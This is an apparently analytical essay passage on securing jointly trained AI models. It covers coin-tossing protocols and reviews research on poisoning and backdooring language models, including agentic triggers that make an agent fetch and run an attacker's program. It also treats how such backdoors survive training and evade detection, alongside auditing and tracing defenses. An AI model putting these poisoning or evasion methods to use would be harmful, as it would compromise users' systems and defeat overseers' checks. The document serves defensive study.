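Goldwasser and colleagues list joint coin tossing among the remedies. Several servers, at least one of them honest, jointly generate the random numbers using a method that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981.

Suppose three parties want a random number from 0 to 99. Each picks one privately, and the result is the sum modulo 100. If they announced their numbers in turn, the last party could choose the result. To prevent this, each party first commits to its number by attaching a long random string to it and publishing a digital fingerprint of the two together. Without the random string, the others could compute the fingerprints of all 100 numbers and see which one matched. The parties reveal their numbers and strings only after all the fingerprints are public, and everyone checks them against the fingerprints.

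| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reveals the committed number | 37 | 82 | 55 | 74 |
| No commitments, and C picks its number last to get 0 | 37 | 82 | 81 | 0 |
| C refuses to reveal, and the others continue without it | 37 | 82 | | 19 |

If A picks its number at random, the sum is random no matter how B and C choose theirs. Each fingerprint should also include the party's name. Otherwise, in a group of two, B could copy A's fingerprint and reveal the same number after A does, so the sum would always be even.

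The last row shows the remaining weakness. C can wait until A and B have revealed their numbers, work out that the result will be 74, and refuse to reveal its own if it would prefer 19. If the others continue without it, a party that wants an odd result can always get one by committing to an odd number. Exactly one of the sums with and without that number is odd, so the party reveals or refuses accordingly. If the others start over whenever someone refuses, C can keep refusing until it likes the result. They should instead exclude C before drawing fresh numbers, which limits t cheaters to at most t + 1 draws. By Cleve's theorem, no protocol can remove this bias completely without an honest majority. With one, the parties can secret-share their committed numbers in advance, so that the others can open the number of anyone who refuses.

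Aborting to get a few extra draws would not be enough to plant the backdoor in a deep network's first layer. In that construction, the trainer designs the matrix around a key, whereas a party that aborts can only choose among fair draws. For a layer with 784 inputs and a key at least as strong as the theorem guarantees, the chance that a fair draw fits a key chosen in advance is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

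Refusing is even less useful when the random numbers stay secret. The parties can create secret starting weights by choosing random shares and never opening the sum. C can still stop the protocol, but it can't base that decision on the weights because it never sees them.

The shares should be uniform numbers, meaning that every value is equally likely. If each party added a number drawn from a bell curve, a cheater could contribute 50 and shift the weight by 50. A uniform sum modulo 100 stays uniform whatever the cheater adds. The parties can then convert the sum on shares. For instance, 74 becomes 0.74, and multiplying by 0.2 and subtracting 0.1 gives a starting weight of 0.048, drawn evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the program calls for a bell curve, they can use a standard formula on two uniform numbers u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1:

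z = √(−2 ln u₀) × cos(2πu₁)

This takes a logarithm, a square root and a cosine for each weight, but only once, before training begins.

The parties should agree on the program and submit their data before they generate the random values used in training. Otherwise, a party that knew the shuffling order could choose examples to suit it, and one that knew the starting weights could propose a program that exploits them.

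### Poisoned data

Like the imaginary trustee, a secure protocol accepts whatever data a party submits, including poisoned examples.

An attacker may need very few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered a fixed number of documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but 100 were too few. The largest model trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

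If 250 poisoned documents were still enough to plant a behavior in a run of ten trillion tokens, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned. Nobody has tested that scale, and behaviors harder to teach than gibberish may take more documents. But in joint training, each party may supply a large part of the data, so it could submit thousands of times as many poisoned documents.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analyzed how strong a trigger must be in a single-neuron model when only a fraction π of the data carries it. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times as strong in the second. The ability to learn features,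 which makes neural networks useful, also makes them pick up rare triggers more easily. A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, although experiments with small image classifiers showed the same pattern.

#### Harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a more dangerous behavior, in which a trigger makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training used clean data.

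The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target's computer. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
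| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor worked on file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary requests, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

The most effective documents stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary formats such as manuals and notes on software changes, rather than showing an agent carrying out the command. With the file path as trigger, these statements succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a habitual response more easily than a belief about which action a situation requires.

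This attack needed many more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. An outsider might struggle to get half a million documents into a training set, but a party that supplies a third of the data could do it easily.

#### What the poisoner loses by not seeing the weights

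A poisoner who can't see the weights can't tailor examples to the network's current state, measure during training whether the network has learned the backdoor, or add more examples if it hasn't. But the attacker that Hu and colleagues modeled also didn't know the network's architecture, how the program splits text into tokens, or any details of the training. A party to joint training knows all of these, so it can test the attack on a smaller network of its own. It may also be able to try the trigger once the model is in use.

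Joint coin tossing puts the training data in a random order, so an attacker can't choose when the model sees its poisoned examples. This might matter because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, so an attacker would probably want its examples near the end of training. But their main experiments also used a random order, and 250 poisoned documents were still enough to plant a backdoor.

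Secret starting weights might also block poisoning through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. For example, when a "teacher" model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer cats too. One theoretical explanation depends on both models having the same starting weights, so a party that didn't know the joint model's starting weights could not build a suitable teacher.

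The evidence is mixed on whether subliminal learning works between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two families of chat models, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo model chose tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the untouched model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, data, size or architecture for traits to transfer. Those experiments used base models, which have not been trained to chat, so both results may be correct. Parties should not count on secret starting weights to stop this kind of poisoning.

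### The program and the starting model

Goldwasser and colleagues propose joint coin tossing as a remedy, but they say it works only if the outside company supplies just computing power. If the company also supplies the expertise, it decides what the program does. In joint training, whoever writes the program has the same influence, and a secure protocol will run that program correctly even if it is harmful.

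The harmful part of a training program could be obvious, such as an extra loss term that rewards a hidden behavior, or it could look like a normal design choice. For example, a frozen random first layer is a recognized technique, but the backdoor in a deep network requires one. The backdoor fails if the program generates this layer from jointly tossed coins. It can still work if the program reads the layer from a file of supposedly random numbers, because the program's author chose them. The parties should therefore replace every unexplained constant with one generated from jointly tossed coins.

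MPC adds another place to hide planted behavior, because the parties replace many functions with approximations that work only within a certain range. One simple approximation of eˣ is (1 + x/128)¹²⁸. At x = −1 it gives 0.366, close to the true value of 0.368. At x = −270 the true value is practically zero, but the approximation gives about 590,000, so softmax would give enormous weight to an item it should ignore. A careful program cuts off such inputs, but a dishonest author could omit the cutoff and prepare an input that reaches the faulty range. This attack is hypothetical, but to guard against it the parties would have to review the approximations as well as the training method.

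#### A downloaded base model

The forms of joint training that use the fewest resources start from an existing model, which may already contain a backdoor. The experiments by Hu and colleagues show that clean training may not remove it. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The parties could expect a similar problem if a contractor did the early training and they did the rest jointly.

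A dishonest supplier can also edit a finished model before publishing it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for image classifiers that adds small changes along a secret direction to the last layers of the network, then covers them with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. Further training on clean data only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

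They also prove that no efficient detector can find the change, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a hidden direction in which noisy data vary slightly more than in others. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model to which the same kind of noise has been added, and Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process produces such a noisy model. The proof therefore doesn't show that a detector would fail to distinguish the backdoored model from a normally trained one.

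Their own method changes only one layer, strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. It worked on two common types of image classifier and withstood several methods for removing backdoors. They conjecture that nobody can detect it, but do not prove this.

Some backdoors are designed to survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every weight, so gradient descent never changes it. The parties would notice if a base model did not learn at all, so a supplier might protect only the part that contains the backdoor. Gradient descent already leaves most natural versions of the signature check unchanged.

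Comparing the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's shows whether someone changed the file during the download, but not whether the publisher is honest. The parties can rule out a backdoor in the base model only by starting from jointly chosen random weights, which requires all the computation of joint training from scratch.

### Changes after the weights are opened

Once the parties open the weights, each can edit its own copy. For example, a party could add a signature check or use the method of Choudhary and colleagues, which needs no control over the original training.

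A published fingerprint of the weights exposes such edits, even those that other tests miss, but only if somebody can see the edited file. If one party runs the model as an online service, its users can't tell which weights produced the answers they receive. If only one party receives the weights, as in VeilTune, the others have no copy to compare, so they would have to compute the fingerprint on shares before handing over the model.

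The table assumes a maliciously secure protocol and no more corrupt parties than it tolerates, except where it says otherwise.

| Route | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One party edits the weights or adds errors during training | Closed | The parties complete all checks before opening any result; with a dishonest majority, a hardness assumption must also hold |
| A group above the threshold edits the weights | Open | None of the protocol's guarantees apply |
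| One party chooses the starting weights or other secret random numbers | Closed | The parties generate them jointly, and at least one party is honest |
| One party influences public random numbers, such as the order of the data | Narrowed; closed with an honest majority that can open missing numbers | The parties commit first and exclude anyone who refuses to reveal |
| One party submits poisoned data | Open | The poisoner can't see the weights or control the order, but experiments succeeded without either |
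| The agreed code, architecture or approximations contain a planted behavior | Open | Narrowed if every party can review the whole program and no constant is unexplained |
| The base model contains a planted behavior | Open | Closed if training starts from jointly chosen random weights |
| One party edits its copy after the weights are opened | Open | Narrowed if others can check the copy's fingerprint; closed while the weights stay in shares |

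## Checking inputs and auditing a model that nobody can read

The secrecy that stops one party from tampering with a shared model also stops the others from inspecting its data and weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own Unextractable Protocol Models make it impossible to inspect or disable the weights, which prevents safety evaluations and could let someone host a harmful AI service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis." They suggest that participants with different interests monitor the model's behavior together and keep a log of measurements that outsiders can check.

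Secrecy also hides honest mistakes in the training data. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes a skin cancer detector that learned to treat rulers in photographs as a sign of melanoma, because most of the training images of malignant growths contained one. Anyone who looked through the images could have noticed the rulers, but in MPC nobody sees all the images.

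### Testing the data before training

The parties can test one another's data without seeing it. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for checking agreed statistical properties of each party's dataset or of the combined data. A simple test might confirm that no recorded age exceeds 200 or that two hospitals' patients have the same average age. Other tests check whether the data represent different groups fairly.

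Each party loads its data before it learns which tests the others want, so it can't adjust the data to pass. It then gives every other party a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the data passes the tests without revealing anything else about it. Each proof involves only one party's data, so it takes much less work than a joint computation. A further check confirms that the party trains on the same data it tested. The protocol withstands cheating by all but one of the parties.

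Testing several attributes at once is harder. Five attributes with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. To count these on shares, the parties would have to update every counter for each record, since updating only one would reveal the record's group. Chang and colleagues use random sums instead.

Suppose 30 records should divide evenly among three groups but instead divide into 13, 9 and 8. The differences from 10 are 3, −1 and −2, and their squares add up to 14, which measures the imbalance. To estimate this number, the party gives each group a random sign, adds up the signs of all the records, and compares the result with the total an even split would give.

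| Signs of the groups | Total | Total for an even split | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| + + − | 14 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| + − + | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| + − − | −4 | −10 | 6 | 36 |

The last column averages exactly 14. With thousands of groups, a limited number of random sign patterns gives a good estimate. This made such tests up to 10,000 times faster.

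Statistical tests can find carelessly prepared or unbalanced data, but a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would hardly change any average. The parties also have to decide in advance what to test for.

In *Cerebro*, by Zheng, Deng and colleagues, each party commits to its dataset before training, so it can't substitute a clean one if the others audit it later. The system also lets the parties set rules for who receives the results. Liao and colleagues point out that Cerebro cannot recognize a maliciously built dataset.

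### Limiting each contributor's influence

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, measured how easily one contributor can poison joint training. When they trained classifiers under MPC on data from 20 owners, poisoning one owner's data planted a backdoor that worked every time. A similar attack on particular test examples succeeded over 83% of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests revealed neither attack.

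One defense against poisoned data is to train 20 models instead of one. Each owner trains a model on its own data in plaintext, then splits the model and some held-out examples into shares. Working only on shares, the servers test every model on the combined held-out examples, discard the inaccurate models, and answer questions by majority vote among the rest, so a poisoned dataset affects only one vote.

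Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with up to nine poisoned owners out of 20. At that level, the defense depends on the honest models being accurate. If nine models vote for the attacker's answer, that answer wins when at least two of the 11 honest models also vote for it by mistake. If each honest model independently makes that mistake 5% of the time, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time.

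The reported prediction accuracy is comparable to that of joint training. Training one neural network was 39 times faster and used 36 times less communication than with a four-party protocol, because the owners did most of the computation locally.

However, this approach defeats much of the purpose of joint training. Each owner can read, copy and alter the model it contributes, and no model learns from more than one owner's data. For a large language model, every party would have to pay for its own training run. Two parties could not settle a disagreement by voting. With three, a dishonest party would win the vote whenever one of the honest models made the mistake that party wanted.

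### Receipts for a later audit

Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc, a system that ties a model's answers to the data and weights behind them. It works as follows:

1. Each data owner commits to its data, and the servers check that the shares they received match the commitment.
2. The servers draw the random numbers together and train the model. They commit to both, and then they and the data owners sign all the commitments.
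3. When a client asks a question, the servers add commitments to the question and the answer. The client keeps the signed commitments as a receipt.
4. If the client later requests an audit, everyone enters the original data, model, question and answer again. The servers check them against the receipt and then compute the audit on shares.

If an input doesn't match, the servers know who supplied it. A party that stops the audit also reveals itself, because this phase has identifiable abort. Clients can't request audits of answers they never received.

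The obvious way to check an input is to recompute its digital fingerprint on shares, but this is slow. Arc instead treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the data 3, 1 and 4, the polynomial is

g(z) = 3z + z² + 4z³

The owner commits to the polynomial with one short value. At the audit, the parties toss coins to choose a point, such as z = 2, and use their shares to compute g(2) = 3·2 + 1·4 + 4·8 = 42. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial has this value at that point. If the owner had entered 3, 1 and 5 instead, the shares would give 50, and the proof would fail. A random mask keeps the value hidden. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with a very large modulus, a cheater has almost no chance of passing.

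The table shows how much time the commitments added to training with three honest-but-curious servers on a local network. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the larger figures.

| Model | Weights | Training | Added by Arc | Added by fingerprints | Added by a method based on Cerebro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
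| Digit classifier | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Photograph classifier | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 2,500 examples | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

A receipt for one answer is 720 bytes, however large the model is. The method based on Cerebro needs 11 GB for BERT because it commits to every number separately.

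In the published version of Arc, the model's owners receive it in plaintext, although Lycklama and colleagues say they could easily extend the protocol to give the owners shares instead. Receipts also guarantee only that an audit examines the original inputs, so the audit may still miss the problem.

### Tracing a bad answer to a contributor

If a model gives a suspicious answer, the parties may want to know whose data caused it. One method makes the model unlearn each party's data in turn and checks whether the answer disappears. Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues built such a tool in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*. It can fail when two parties submit similar poisoned examples, because the backdoor can survive the removal of either party's data alone.

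Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, compare gradients instead. They compute the gradient that would teach the model the bad answer and look for training examples whose gradients point in a similar direction. Suppose the bad answer's gradient is (3, 4). An example with the gradient (4, 3) has a similarity of

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

where each 5 is the length of a gradient. An example with the gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. UTrace adds up the similarities at several checkpoints.

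Each party's score is the average similarity of its most suspicious examples, typically the top 32, because an average over all its data would hide a few poisoned examples. If 32 of a party's 10,000 examples have a similarity of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the overall average is only 0.003.

Rose and colleagues tried ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images), EMBER (malware) and SST-2 (film reviews). In most tests, one to four of the ten data owners were malicious. The table shows how often UTrace and the unlearning method identified a malicious owner on CIFAR-10. Rose and colleagues set the thresholds so that ordinary errors would cause 0.1% of innocent owners to be accused.

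| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a visible trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets, altered to defeat unlearning | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Subpopulation: false labels for one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew: slightly altered images, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
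| Sleeper Agent: slightly altered images, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Both methods do poorly on the last two attacks, especially when the attacker spreads the poisoned examples among four owners. These examples look much like honest data, so their gradients stand out less.

Preparing UTrace for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with honest-but-curious servers on a local network, and each investigation then took less than a minute. With malicious security, preparation took 1,372 hours and each investigation took less than four minutes.

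Preparation would add a lot of computation for a language model. At every checkpoint, UTrace runs a forward pass over all the training data, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on that data once. A large language model is trained on most of its data only once or a few times, so three checkpoints could double the computation.

UTrace also assumes that fewer than half of the owners are malicious. It would be harder to apply with two or three parties, since it identifies malicious owners by comparing them with the others. If the planted behavior came from the program or the base model, no party's data would necessarily stand out.

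### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A single trainer can also prove that it followed the agreed program. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, in which the trainer commits to its data and uses public random numbers to order the examples. The trainer then trains the model and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of every step. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the data or weights. The trainer can later prove the result of an audit, such as whether a copyrighted image was in the training data.

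Proofs of training give much less protection than MPC because the prover sees the whole model and can copy it, use it alone or withhold it from the others. The proofs only stop the prover from secretly departing from the program. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the proofs don't prevent data poisoning. The proofs would also miss a backdoor hidden in random numbers that the prover chose.

Proofs could still help if a contractor did the early training, as in Forethought's plan. The contractor could prove that it ran the agreed program on the committed data, with random numbers from a joint coin toss. This would rule out secret edits to the weights before the handover, but it would not stop the contractor from copying them.

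Proving one training step on a single image took 26 to 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that proving an entire fine-tuning run for an image classifier can cost as little as $282, with accuracy within 1 point of ordinary training. Their most expensive audit cost $8,456 and examined how a film recommender would respond to different training data or settings, which required proofs of two training runs.

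Proofs for language models have so far covered much less than full training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves the training of an adapter. A step with 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof in 0.2 seconds. At the same rate, proving training on ten trillion tokens would take one machine 2,600 years, even if updates to all the weights took no longer to prove than updates to an adapter. But many machines could share the work, because the trainer already knows the weights at every step and can prove different steps at the same time.

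Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving a language model's full training takes too much computation to be practical, so their system has the trainer prove how well the finished model scores on texts chosen under an auditor's rules. For a model with 13 billion weights, this took 131 seconds for the operations they covered. The time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof reveals no more than an ordinary test of the model's behavior. A backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the texts would not affect the score.

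### Inspecting a model on shares

The parties can also inspect a finished model without revealing its weights, because MPC can run any inspection that a program could run on plaintext weights. MPC's overhead is one obstacle, and some backdoors would go undetected even if the weights were inspected in plaintext.

**Behavioral tests.** The simplest way to inspect the model is to ask it many questions and examine the answers. At PUMA's speed for a model with seven billion weights, generating 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take more than five years on one set of servers.

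Such tests can find common faults but will probably miss a rare trigger, and no efficient test can find a backdoor that responds only to digital signatures. Arc's robustness audit has a similar limitation. It adds random noise to an input many times and checks whether the answer stays the same, but random noise would almost never produce a secret trigger.

The parties could search for triggers by starting with random text, computing on shares which changes make a suspected behavior more likely, and repeating. Each attempt takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass. They also have to guess which behavior to look for, such as the download command in the attack by Hu and colleagues.

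Gradient search may find an ordinary trigger that the model learned from poisoned data. It doesn't help find a valid signature when the trigger requires one, because the model treats an almost valid signature exactly like a completely wrong one.

**Interpretability.** Researchers also study a network's internal values, for example to find a pattern that appears when the model is lying. If researchers know the pattern, the parties can measure it on shares and open only the score. But researchers often need to see many internal values before they know what to measure, and opening those values can reveal the model, as in the copying attack by Xie and colleagues. The parties could develop their methods on a similar model in plaintext and run only the final tests on shares.

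White-box undetectable backdoors stay hidden even from someone with full access to the weights, though the proofs cover only special kinds of networks. For a language model trained in the usual way, nobody has shown either that interpretability must fail or that it can reliably find what a party has planted.

Every inspection also needs a quorum. In a 2-of-2 arrangement, the party that planted the behavior can block an inspection by refusing to take part. The parties should therefore agree on the inspections before training and treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement.

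### Deterring a party that might escape detection

A party might not plant a behavior in the model if it expects the others to trace that behavior once it appears. Rose and colleagues recommend tracing as an additional defense against attacks that get past the checks during training.

Suppose planting a behavior is worth G to a party, the others trace it with probability p, and they then impose a penalty L. The party expects to lose by planting it if

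pL > G

so the penalty must exceed G/p. With the BadNets attack and a single malicious owner, UTrace's detection rate of 99.8% means that a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. For Sleeper Agent, the penalty must be nearly three times the gain with one malicious owner and about 600 times with four. A careful attacker would choose the attack that is hardest to trace.

Commitments and receipts strengthen deterrence because they stop the culprit from replacing its data later. They also make it harder to frame an innocent party with an answer that the model never gave. Someone could still report an honest error as an attack, but UTrace assumes that nobody does. Somebody also has to notice the bad behavior, and a slight bias in favor of one party's products or interests might never attract attention.

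Deterrence could work reasonably well between companies if the likely gain is a commercial advantage and courts can impose large damages. It is much weaker if a single backdoor could give one party control over the others' computers, weapons or courts, because the gain would be enormous and the others might no longer be able to impose a penalty, even if they knew who was responsible. The culprit could also delete its shares to obstruct the investigation.

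A long record of good behavior by the model would offer little reassurance, because a party that planted a backdoor can wait to trigger it until the model has enough power. If the parties were AIs that shut down after merging, as Dai proposed, nobody would be left to punish.
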